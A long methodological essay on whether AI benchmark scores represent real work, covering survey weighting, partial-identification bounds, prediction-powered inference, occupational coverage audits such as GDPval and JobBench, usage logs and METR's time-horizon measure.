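Because the model treats all occupation effects as draws from one distribution, it pulls extreme results from small strata towards the average. If true pass rates vary between occupations with a standard deviation of 15 points around 40%, a simplified calculation estimates the pass rate for legal work at about 27% instead of zero. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog reply to Mercer and colleagues, argues that complex methods such as MRP help mainly by letting analysts adjust for more variables.

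MRP also produces an estimate for an occupation with no tasks, using the average of the others. That may be reasonable if the tasks are missing by accident. But if the designers left out nursing because nursing tasks were hard to turn into a test, those tasks may also be hard for the model.

### Errors in the reference

All these methods assume the reference is correct, and the 7.6% in the example is doubtful. Wang and colleagues built it from federal data on individual occupations, updated in 2024. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics put computer and mathematical occupations at 3.4% of employment in May 2024, and its *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) gives the same share a year later. With the official figure, the weighted estimate falls from 42.3% to 41.0%. The difference is small here because software is a small part of the target under either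 figure.

The choice of reference can matter much more than that. Employment figures count people rather than tasks, and those people may never give their work to a model. If the evaluator instead used a log of requests to an AI system, and 40% of the requests concerned software, the estimate would be 52%. But the log would represent only people who already use that system.

Reference data also go out of date. Mercer and colleagues warn that Americans' party loyalties shift over time, so a pollster who weights to old figures could hide a real change in opinion. A benchmark weighted to last year's requests could similarly miss a shift towards harder tasks.

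### How much bias weighting removes

Mercer and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tested weighting on surveys with known answers. They commissioned three online surveys, each with more than 10,000 respondents from a panel of volunteers, and compared the results with high-quality US federal surveys on 24 questions, from voting to food allergies. From each survey they repeatedly drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and weighted them by seven methods. These were raking, inverse-probability weighting, matching (which keeps only the respondents most similar to a model sample of the population) and four combinations of the three. They tried each method first with demographic traits alone, then with party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity added.

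Without weights, the estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting by demographics reduced the error to 7.6 points. Adding the political traits reduced it to 6 points at best, which left about 70% of the bias. The choice of statistical method made little difference, since none of the more elaborate ones beat raking by more than 0.3 points.

Larger samples didn't help much either. With raking on all the traits, the average bias was 6.3 points for both 2,000 and 8,000 interviews, while the margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5.

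The average hides large differences between topics. Adjusting on the full set of traits removed more than half of the 22.3-point raw error on political engagement. This makes sense because registered voters were overrepresented and registration is closely linked to voting. The weighted samples still overestimated 2014 turnout by 17 points, although some of that may come from people who falsely claimed to have voted.

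Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The panels contained too many highly educated people but also too many people on low incomes, so reducing the weight of the highly educated lowered the samples' incomes further. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) cites earlier theoretical work by Horowitz and Manski showing that conventional weights can worsen bias when nothing is known about why people fail to respond.

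The same thing could happen to the invented benchmark. Suppose its designers took the 100 non-software tasks from specialists' hardest cases, and the model would pass 65% of ordinary work outside software. The true average for the workforce is then 65.4%. The raw score of 64% was nearly right because the excess of easy software tasks happened to offset the excess of hard cases elsewhere. Weighting by occupation corrects only the excess of software tasks and gives 42.3%, which is 23 points too low.

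For benchmarks, as for survey panels, weights probably reduce bias only if the traits used for weighting are closely related to the outcome. There is no reason to expect them to remove the same 30% of bias from a benchmark as from a survey panel. For a model's pass rate, the length of a task or the clarity of its instructions may be more useful than the occupation it comes from, but labour statistics record neither length nor clarity.

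### Why measured traits cannot certify an estimate

No list of traits, however long, can guarantee that a weighted estimate is right. Suppose the target population has a million tasks, of which 76,000 are software tasks. In one possible version, A, the model would pass 70% of software tasks and 40% of the rest, for an overall pass rate of 42.3%. In another, B, it would pass 70% of software tasks but only 10% of the rest, for an overall pass rate of 14.6%.

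Both versions have the same software share, so the external reference fits them equally well. Both could also have produced the benchmark. B contains 92,400 non-software tasks that the model can do, and the benchmark includes only 40 such tasks. Selection from B would yield 40 passes in 100 if tasks that the model can do were six times as likely to be selected as tasks that it can't. The evaluator therefore has the same 500 results and the same reference in both cases, so any method that uses only these data must give the same estimate for A and B. That estimate must be wrong by almost 14 points or more for at least one of them.

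The argument still applies when the evaluator measures more traits. Let $x$ stand for any combination of measured traits, $P(x)$ for its share of the target, and $p(x)$ for the pass rate on tested tasks with those traits. One population that fits the data has pass rate $p(x)$ for every $x$, so its average is $\sum_x P(x)p(x)$. Another has the same shares but a different pass rate $q(x)$, so its average is $\sum_x P(x)q(x)$. The two match on every measured trait, so a classifier given task descriptions that contain only those traits can't distinguish them. If some tasks with identical measured traits could have different outcomes, the evaluator has to make an assumption about how tasks were selected to choose between $p(x)$ and $q(x)$.

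Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a closely related result for classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume full knowledge of a source population, including its correct labels, and of the inputs in a target population, but no target labels. In this setting, one can determine a classifier's accuracy on the target only if the data and assumptions together fix how labels depend on inputs in the target population.

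Suppose a hospital starts to see more cloudy lung X-rays. Cloudy X-rays may have become more common while still indicating pneumonia as often as before, or pneumonia may have become more common, in which case a cloudy X-ray indicates it more often. The X-rays alone could look the same either way. Garg and colleagues construct a mathematical case of this kind in which the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. More X-rays without diagnoses wouldn't show which assumption is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that more unlabelled data describe the inputs more precisely but can't show which process produced the labels.

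An assumption that nobody can prove may still work well in practice. Garg and colleagues also propose a method that predicts a classifier's accuracy on new data from its own confidence. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the source data. The share of target examples above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that it must fail for some kinds of change between source and target, and a user without target labels can't be sure that none of these has occurred.

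### Worst-case and sensitivity bounds

Instead of choosing one assumption, an evaluator can report every average that the data allow. Economists call this partial identification. Dominitz and Manski explain it with polls in which some people would refuse to answer, and the same formula applies to untested kinds of work. Let $c$ be the share of the target that the benchmark covers and $\theta_c$ the pass rate in that part. The pass rate in the uncovered part must lie between 0 and 1, so the overall pass rate $\theta$ satisfies

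$$c\,\theta_c\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;c\,\theta_c+(1-c).$$

Suppose the benchmark has no tasks from 30% of the target, and the weighted estimate of 42.3% is right for the other 70%. The model's overall pass rate is then between 29.6% and 59.6%. The interval is 30 points wide because 30% of the target is missing, and adding tasks from the kinds of work already covered can't narrow it. An evaluator who has to give one number can report the midpoint, 44.6%, which is off by at most 15 points.

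These bounds still assume that post-stratification is valid for the covered part of the target. Without that assumption, every untested task counts as missing. With 500 tasks tested out of a million, the bounds would run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Dominitz and Manski show how wide bounds can be, using a presidential poll from the summer of 2024. The *New York Times* and Siena College interviewed 1,532 registered voters after trying to reach more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. Donald Trump had 54.4% support among those who chose one of the two main candidates. The poll's published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points, but if nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, his true share could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

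Worst-case bounds on a poll result allow for the possibility that all the non-respondents preferred the same candidate, which few people would believe. William Cochran, an early authority on sampling, considered such bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too cautious, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that narrowing them requires further information or assumptions. A pollster who reports a single figure is assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents, at least after weighting. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a "vast middle ground" between that assumption and none.

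Sensitivity bounds belong to this middle ground. The evaluator allows the pass rate in the covered part of the target to differ from the weighted estimate by up to $\delta$ in either direction. As long as $\theta_c\pm\delta$ stays between 0 and 1, the bounds become

$$c(\theta_c-\delta)\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;c(\theta_c+\delta)+(1-c).$$

If untested tasks in the covered strata may be up to 10 points easier or harder than the tested ones, the interval for the invented benchmark widens to between 22.6% and 66.6%. That is too wide to show whether the model would pass half of the workforce's tasks, but it supports a claim that the model would pass at least a fifth.

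The evaluator can also start from a claim and calculate how large an error would make it false. Suppose the benchmark covered all kinds of work and someone wanted to claim that the model passes fewer than half of all tasks. The claim would hold unless the weighted estimate was at least 7.7 points too low. Readers could then judge whether an error that large was likely.

Choosing $\delta$ takes outside knowledge. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) notes that an omitted trait causes bias only through the part that the measured traits don't explain. For example, age and education partly predict interest in politics, so weighting on them removes some of the bias from omitting it. Similarly, if short tasks tend to be tidy, weighting a benchmark by task length may remove some of the bias from choosing tidy tasks. Repeated measurements on fresh tasks, such as the replication of the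 image benchmark ImageNet, can also suggest how large $\delta$ should be. But the value remains a judgement, and an interval based on too small a $\delta$ may not contain the true value.

### Outcomes from a random sample

An evaluator needs outcomes from the target to rule out population B, but a small random sample is enough for a rough answer. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is at most 19.6 points wide, compared with 30 for the worst-case bounds and 44 for the sensitivity bounds above. It also requires no assumption about how the designers chose the benchmark. If the model passed 25 tasks, the interval would run from about 16.5% to 33.5%, which would be strong evidence against the weighted estimate of 42.3%. A result of 42 passes would support the estimate, but only to within about ten points.

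Drawing such a sample requires a list of every task in the target. A company may have one for its support tickets, but nobody has one for the American economy. Some of the sampled tasks may also be impossible to grade. If ten of the 100 have no usable outcome, worst-case bounds widen the interval by ten percentage points. Replacing those ten with tasks that are easier to grade would bring back the original problem of selecting tasks for convenience.

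The large benchmark can still help to make the small sample more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few measured outcomes with many predictions. Suppose a company has descriptions of 100,000 target tasks, and uses the results of an old benchmark to train a predictor $f$ that guesses whether the model will pass each one. It then runs the model on a random sample of $n=100$ target tasks. Writing $\tilde X_j$ for the $N=100{,}000$ tasks without outcomes and $(X_i,Y_i)$ for the 100 with outcomes, the estimate is

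$$\hat\theta^{PP}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr).$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it for the predictor's average error. Suppose the predictor gives a pass rate of 42% over the 100,000 tasks. If it predicts 41% on the random sample and the model passes 30%, its predictions are 11 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 31%. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. The method requires a random sample but no assumption about the predictor's quality, so the predictor can be built from badly biased data.

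A better predictor gives a narrower interval. The 95% interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

to each side, where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the prediction errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ that of the predictions. If the predictor guesses pass or fail correctly for 90% of tasks, 100 outcomes give an interval of about ±6.2 points, which would otherwise take about 250. A predictor that knows only whether a task is software gains almost nothing, because occupation is a poor guide to which individual tasks the model will pass.

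A predictor that was right only half the time would widen the interval to about ±14 points, so using it would be worse than ignoring it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI evaluation, describes a version that multiplies each prediction by a tunable number $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, the estimate is just the average of the random sample, and a well-chosen $\lambda$ keeps the predictions from increasing the variance.

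The 100 measured outcomes have to come from the target. If the evaluator used 100 tasks from the old benchmark instead, the second term would measure the predictor's error on the benchmark. In population B, a predictor trained on the benchmark would predict a 40% pass rate on non-software tasks, and the model would pass about 40% of the benchmark tasks used to check the predictor. The correction would be near zero, and the estimate would stay close to 42.3% even though the true value was 14.6%.

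## Comparing benchmark tasks with labour statistics and usage records

Benchmark designers seldom draw their tasks at random, so their selection needs to be compared with an external reference. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of the 445 benchmarks used random sampling for at least some tasks, and 7.0% used it alone. Convenience sampling was more common, with 12.3% using only that method and another 27.0% combining it with others, for a total of 39.3%. The review's recommendations mention only the 27.0%, which readers could mistake for the total.

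Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut these to 522 using their titles and abstracts. A team of 29 experts then read the papers and kept 445. One expert answered a list of questions about each benchmark, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

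To check the answers, two reviewers separately coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers. Bean and colleagues measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by guessing and 1 if they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, but was only 0.122 for the question of how designers had sampled their tasks. Reviewers could tick several sampling methods, and a pair counted as agreeing if the methods both had ticked made up more than 30% of those either had ticked. Even under that lenient rule, a kappa of 0.122 means they agreed on about 56% of the papers, when guessing would give 50%.

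The figure of 39.3% is therefore rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. The reviewers agreed better (a kappa of 0.561) on where benchmark items came from, and those results support the general picture. Designers reused items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% of cases, and took them from human exams and other existing sources in 38.2%. These items keep features that suited their original purpose, such as the easy arithmetic of the AIME, which students take without a calculator. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release on their own.

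### Matching agent benchmarks to occupations

A convenience sample can still resemble its target, through luck or good judgement, but checking this requires a record of real work. Wang and colleagues used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the duties of 1,016 occupations. They compared it with the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that work through a task step by step in an environment such as a web browser.

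Wang and colleagues sorted work in two ways. The first classification divides 23 job families, such as legal work or management, into occupations and then into specific duties, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries". It includes 743 occupations and 5,806 duties that involve using a computer. The second has 41 work activities that recur across occupations, such as getting information, arranged in nine groups under four headings. They call these activities skills.

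GPT-5 received the instructions for each benchmark task and the list of categories, and returned every category that applied. Most tasks (77.1%) fell into more than one job family. The model gave no usable category for 8.8% of tasks in the first classification and 4.5% in the second.

To save money, Wang and colleagues labelled only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. For the larger benchmarks, they added tasks in batches of five until new batches added hardly any new categories. As a result, WorkArena, WebShop and ColBench, which contain 68% of all the tasks, make up only 14% of the labelled ones. Limiting these benchmarks is reasonable because many of their tasks are near-copies of each other. But the published shares describe the labelled set, and a different stopping rule would have produced somewhat different shares.

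The labelled tasks are concentrated in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up only 7.6% of American employment even by the audit's high figure. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples, legal work for 0.3%, and architecture and engineering for 0.7%. These fields also involve plenty of computer work. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

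Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when workers are weighted by the skill's importance in their occupation. Few tasks involve dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers prefer work they can specify in a short text and grade automatically.

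The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the language model's labels. In the main text, two annotators examined 90 randomly chosen tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students examined 20 tasks from each benchmark, which would total more than 800, and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. The students saw the model's answer and judged whether it was appropriate. People tend to accept plausible suggestions they wouldn't have made themselves, so these percentages probably overstate how accurate the labels are.

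Errors on this scale can't explain the concentration on computing, but they matter for small categories. The paper calculates its shares from 19,179 examples, nearly twice the number of tasks labelled, presumably because a task counts once for each job family it belongs to. Legal work's 0.3% would be about 60 of these examples. The model assigned no job family to about 820 tasks, so a small number of missed legal tasks among them would noticeably change the legal share.

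The audit also leaves out benchmarks that ask for a single answer, such as exam questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the fields that agent benchmarks neglect have plenty of these. The 0.3% is therefore evidence that few developers test agents on legal work, but not that language models are rarely tested on legal questions.

### What the coverage percentages count

Wang and colleagues also report how much of each classification a benchmark covers. They define the coverage of a set of tasks $\mathcal E$ on a classification $T$ as

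$$c(\mathcal E,T)=\frac{|\varphi(\mathcal E)|}{|\mathcal P(T)|}.$$

The numerator is the number of distinct paths that GPT-5 assigned to the tasks, and the denominator is the number of paths in the classification. Each path is supposed to run from the top of the classification to one of its most specific categories, so a reader would expect the denominator for occupations to be in the hundreds or thousands.

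The simplest reading of the published coverage figures is that a benchmark covers a job family as soon as one of its tasks belongs there, although the appendix doesn't explain the calculation. Every figure for job families is a multiple of 1/23. For example, the 56.5% for all 43 benchmarks together is 13/23. The skill figures are multiples of 1/41, except for three that are exact ninths and so match the nine groups one level up.

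*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of professional assignments, which has the highest combined coverage of any benchmark in the audit. The fractions below follow from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks labelled | Coverage of job families | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 11 of 23 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 300 | 47.8% | 11 of 23 |
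| ColBench (synthetic programming and design tasks) | 860 | 43.5% | 10 of 23 |
| Remote Labor Index (remote-work projects) | 9 | 21.7% | 5 of 23 |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 300 | 13.0% | 3 of 23 |

Nine Remote Labor Index tasks cover more than a fifth of the job families. A family may therefore be counted as covered because of a single task, on which a model's pass rate can only be 0% or 100%. The coverage percentages also depend on how broad the categories are. GDPval covers 44 of the 743 occupations that involve computer work, or about 6%, but nearly half of the job families.

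High coverage doesn't imply realistic tasks either. ColBench's coverage is within one family of GDPval's, but Wang and colleagues cite ColBench as an example of automatically generated benchmarks that capture only simplified fragments of real work. They note that a task can be relevant to an occupation without having the scope or complexity of the actual work.

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues do test the sampling procedure. They shuffled the labelled tasks 500 times and applied their stopping rule to each new order. They report coverage with the Chao1 estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. SWE-bench's coverage of job families is 80.0% in this test but 13.0% in the main results, so the two figures evidently measure different things. The higher one seems to be the share of the job families within SWE-bench that the labelled tasks captured. The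 test shows that the order of the labelled tasks made little difference. It can't reveal a category that appears only among the 16,533 unlabelled tasks in WorkArena, because it used only tasks that GPT-5 had already labelled.

The concentration on computing doesn't depend on this formula, because it comes from counting tasks. It remains the audit's best-supported result.

### How GDPval chose its tasks

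Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations using data on the American economy, whereas most designers in the audit started with tasks they could get. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP and looked in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, which gave 44 occupations. They had GPT-4o classify every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting by O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. People in the chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

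The developers then recruited professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. These experts wrote requests based on their own past work and supplied a finished deliverable for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. They also matched each request to an O*NET task, which helped the developers spread the requests across each occupation's duties. After several rounds of review, the benchmark had 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Five per occupation are public, and the published model results come from these 220.

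GDPval selected occupations by explicit rules but did not randomly sample tasks within them. The tasks came from work that the recruited experts had done, remembered and could turn into a self-contained assignment. Applicants needed a record of promotion and professional recognition, and the listed former employers include Goldman Sachs, Google and the US Department of Defense. Routine work at small firms may therefore be scarcer in GDPval than in the occupations themselves. Reviewers rated how representative each task was of its occupation, which probably removed some atypical ones. But experts who can recognise a typical task may not know how often tasks of that kind occur.

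The selection rules exclude any occupation that is less than 60% digital, including its digital tasks. For the occupations that qualify, the benchmark can represent only the digital part. Occupations with few workers or low pay rarely reach the top five in a sector. Within the chosen occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded physical tasks and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

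These exclusions probably favour the models. Work that depends on asking a colleague or knowing how a firm does things is likely to be harder for a system that has only a written prompt. GDPval tasks also come with their full context, whereas real workers often have to find out what the assignment is. Patwardhan and colleagues removed context from some prompts, and the model they tested did worse. This shows the direction of the bias for one omitted feature, but nobody can run the same test on the excluded tasks because the benchmark doesn't contain them.

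The average score isn't weighted by wages, even though wages determined which occupations were included. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so one with ten times the total pay of another counts the same. In the 2025 results, graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be at least as good as the human expert's. Reweighting this average by wages would mean relying on only five public tasks per occupation.

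The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) starts from contract work instead. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as measuring complete remote-work projects against contractors' pay. A market price is useful evidence that somebody wanted the work done, but a client who hires a remote contractor must be able to describe the job, hand it over and recognise a finished result. A sampling frame of such projects therefore leaves out on-site work and most of what salaried employees do in a continuing role, such as supervising staff or responding to events during the day.

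### Different tasks from the same occupation

Li and colleagues built their own benchmark, JobBench, around the work people want to hand over to AI. They used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take on the O*NET duties of their occupation. JobBench covers 35 occupations with high total wages and an average rating above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Its 130 tasks are based on duties that also scored above 3.

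GDPval and JobBench cover some of the same occupations, but their tasks for an occupation can differ in ways that a measure of occupational coverage would miss. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, a GDPval task for reporters is to produce an edited article from a supplied packet of sources, while a JobBench task is to check water-quality data against official guidance and records from several years. For technical sales representatives, the GDPval task is to revise a price quotation, while the JobBench task is to prepare a complete bid using a site survey, a product catalogue and a competitor's quote.

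Models also score very differently on GDPval and JobBench. Li and colleagues plot scores above 70 on GDPval and below 40 on the harder half of JobBench. The choice of tasks can explain only part of that gap, because the scoring also differs. GDPval compares a model's work with a human's, whereas JobBench gives credit for a group of criteria only if the model meets all of them.

JobBench also has a selection problem. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if more than 90% of its scoring rules were satisfied by at least one agent. This is a sensible way to find faulty rules, since a rule that no agent satisfies may be wrong. But it also removes tasks with parts that are too hard for all the agents, so selection depends directly on the performance being measured. In the tasks that remained, agents had satisfied 95.4% of the rules at least once. Li and colleagues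 take this as evidence that the rules are achievable, but the filter guaranteed a figure above 90%. Comparing JobBench with O*NET could not reveal the missing hard tasks, because O*NET doesn't record which duties AI agents cannot do.

### Coverage offered as proof of realism

Some developers use coverage to argue that a benchmark reflects real work. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) present 14,855 business questions in *BizCompass*, ranging from multiple-choice questions on economic theory to portfolio management tasks. They organise the applied questions around three roles (analysis, trading and consulting) and calculate that these roles account for 95.56% of employment.

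That percentage counts only people who work in three O*NET career clusters (management and entrepreneurship, marketing and sales, and financial services). Hao and colleagues first picked these clusters, which contain 156 occupations, and a language model then assigned each occupation to one of the roles or to none. It placed 126 of them in a role, and those 126 employ 95.56% of the people in the three clusters.

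The role definition of consulting, providing specialised expertise that helps businesses achieve goals and solve problems, could describe a large share of office jobs. Trading is defined narrowly as buying and selling stocks and shares in financial markets, yet it accounts for 23.2% of employment in the clusters. It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of people in management, marketing, sales and finance trade securities. The language model may have classified ordinary sales jobs as trading.

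In a second calculation, Hao and colleagues collected the O*NET tasks of the 126 occupations and used a language model to check whether each was related to any of the benchmark's task labels for that role. The model classified 88.2% of tasks as related in analysis, 91.1% in consulting and 70.5% in trading. One label, "risk management", matched 76% of the analysis tasks on its own. They conclude from these results that BizCompass appears to reflect real work and suits a wide range of practical applications.

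The model compared O*NET tasks with the benchmark's labels, though, not with its questions, so replacing every question about risk management with a single trivial one would leave the percentages unchanged. The questions can be quite different from the duties they represent. One set, which BizCompass places under fraud detection in consulting, lists a company's financial ratios and asks the model being tested to predict with a "yes" or "no" whether the company will go bankrupt. A consultant investigating fraud would have to decide which records to ask for and explain the conclusion to a client.

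In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim from even fewer tasks. They compared how people and agents carry out 16 assignments, which they estimate represent 287 occupations that use computers and 71.9% of the daily work in them. To make this estimate, they labelled the skills required by 2,131 computer-based duties from O*NET. Five broad skills that seemed feasible to automate (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) appear in 71.9% of the duties. The 16 assignments include examples of all five, such as designing a logo and checking attendance data.

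Sixteen tasks is a reasonable number for the study's main purpose, which was to record in detail how 48 human workers and four agent systems did the same jobs. One finding was that agents wrote programs even for visual work such as design. But treating the writing tasks as representative of every duty that requires writing assumes that agents approach all writing in much the same way, and the percentage of duties that involve writing is no evidence for that. Because there are only five categories and each is broad, 16 tasks can be counted as covering almost any duty.

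### What usage records show

Logs of AI use record how people word their requests, which labour statistics don't. The logs are useful for choosing benchmark tasks because they show what people ask for. Developers also search them for misbehaviour by their models.

*RealSWE* (2026) compared prompts from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with real coding requests logged in SWE-chat. In 88% of the real requests, users gave little more than a short statement of what was wrong or what they wanted, along the lines of "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the benchmark prompts were that sparse, and the others often included steps for reproducing the bug or details of the software environment. The real requests were also mostly casual (86.8%), while 84.8% of the prompts in SWE-bench Verified and all of those in SWE-bench Pro were formal.

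Both sets consist of software tasks, so a comparison by occupation would miss these differences. *RealSWE* infers that the benchmarks probably overestimate how well models code in practice, and GDPval's experiment with reduced context is consistent with this. The prompts alone don't show how large the overestimate is, because a user can answer follow-up questions and a coding agent may find the missing details in the program.

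*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared benchmark questions with real requests by topic, intent and the form of answer wanted. The benchmarks concentrated on climate science and looking up facts, whereas users more often wanted structured explanations and knowledge they could apply. People asked AI systems similar questions to those they asked each other, which is some evidence that the results aren't peculiar to chatbot users. However, the questions people asked each other all came from Reddit, so they are also a convenience sample.

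The largest logs belong to the AI companies. OpenAI has published a study of how people use ChatGPT, and Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on conversations with its Claude models. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers used O*NET to classify millions of conversations, with a hierarchy of tasks that language models built under limited human supervision. This kind of classification lets researchers compare the mix of requests with the mix of jobs in the economy. But each company has records only of its own users, and a 2025 report in Anthropic's series is about the uneven adoption of AI across places and businesses.

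Both the choice of log and its date therefore matter. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared prompts from different periods, user groups and regions using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from near 0 (very different) to 1 (identical). Prompts from different periods had an average similarity of 0.54, and prompts from different regions only 0.05. Models trained on another group's prompts lost an average of 88% of comparisons with models trained on prompts from the group being served. So a benchmark that matches one region's requests could be a poor guide to how well a model serves another region.

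### Work that people don't bring to AI

Even a complete, current and correctly classified usage log can be the wrong reference for a claim about work in general. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage data a lagging indicator. They point to electricity, aircraft and computers, which took years or decades to spread through the economy because organisations had to change their rules, habits and procedures. While organisations adapt, tasks that a model could already do can be missing from the logs. For example, an employer may forbid staff to upload confidential files, or the work may take place in software that the AI system can't reach.

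Other tasks are missing because people who get a poor answer often stop asking for that kind of help, so a task's inclusion in the log depends on how well the model does it. Suppose an office divides its working hours equally between drafting letters and reconciling accounts. This year's model handles 80% of the drafting tasks and 20% of the accounting tasks. Staff know this, so 90% of their requests are for drafting. Next year's model is better at both, and staff begin to trust it with accounts.

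| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Success at drafting | 80% | 90% |
| Success at accounting | 20% | 40% |
| Drafting as a share of requests | 90% | 50% |
| Success rate in the log | 74% | 65% |
| Success rate over all the office's work | 50% | 65% |

This year's success rate in the log is 24 points higher than the model's success rate over the whole workload. The logged rate also fell by nine points between the two years, although the model improved at both kinds of work and its success rate over the whole workload rose by 15 points. An evaluator could avoid this false decline by holding the mix of requests fixed, but that mix would still be the one staff chose when they didn't trust the model with accounts.

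The makeup of usage records also depends on whether they count messages or tasks. Someone who gets a good draft at the first attempt sends one message, while a colleague struggling with a spreadsheet may send fifteen. Counting messages gives the spreadsheet fifteen times the weight of the draft, whereas counting tasks weights them equally. Failed tasks may therefore be overrepresented among messages, even while people avoid whole categories of work in which they expect failure.

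### Counting people, pay, hours or requests

A benchmark's target mix of tasks can differ depending on whether it is based on employment, pay, hours or AI use. For example, a hypothetical care company has 10 managers, who earn $150,000 each, and 50 care assistants, who earn $30,000 each. Each manager spends 35 hours a week at a computer, and each assistant spends one. Only the managers have accounts with an AI system.

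| What is counted | Managers' share | Assistants' share |
|---|---|---|
| People employed | 17% | 83% |
| Total pay | 50% | 50% |
| Hours at a computer | 88% | 12% |
| Requests to the AI system | 100% | 0% |

A benchmark with half its tasks in management would be representative of this company's payroll but badly unrepresentative of its staff. Wang and colleagues report both employment and total pay, and management also has a larger share of the national economy by pay than by headcount. JobBench instead targets the duties that workers most want to give away, which need not take up much of their time or account for much of their pay.

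Hours would suit an employer planning staffing, but they are the hardest of these measures to obtain for individual tasks. O*NET rates how relevant, important and frequent a duty is, but these ratings don't give hours, since a frequent duty may take two minutes and a rare one a month. Wang and colleagues caution that their employment figures for skills, which use O*NET's importance scores, don't represent the number of workers who use each skill in their daily work. An evaluator who wants a target in hours would have to collect time records or ask workers to estimate their hours on each task.

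A company that wants to know how well its AI assistant serves present customers can use its own logs, even if they include no care assistants. A forecast of how AI will affect employment has to include people who have never used it and duties that nobody has yet tried to hand over to it. Labour statistics can supply the shares of those occupations but not the tasks, so someone still has to collect examples of the missing work and test whether the model can do it.

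## Repeating a capability measurement on different tasks

Repeating a measurement on a second set of tasks shows how much the result depended on the first set. But the second set is usually also a convenience sample, and two samples from similar pools may give similar results only because both leave out the same kinds of work.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has several times repeated its best-known measurement, the time horizon, on different tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

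### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three sets. Ninety-seven came from HCAST and take people between a minute and 30 hours, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The team wrote the other 66, which are tasks of a few seconds each, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

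Skilled contractors attempted most of the longer tasks while being timed, and METR staff timed the shortest ones. A task's length is generally the geometric mean time of the people who succeeded. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such times.

The team then ran each model about eight times on each task, converted every score into a pass or a fail, and fitted a curve:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\bigr).$$

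Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's horizon, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t=h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%. METR's typical value for $\beta$ is about 0.6, which means that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would pass about 35% of two-hour tasks and 80% of twelve-minute tasks.

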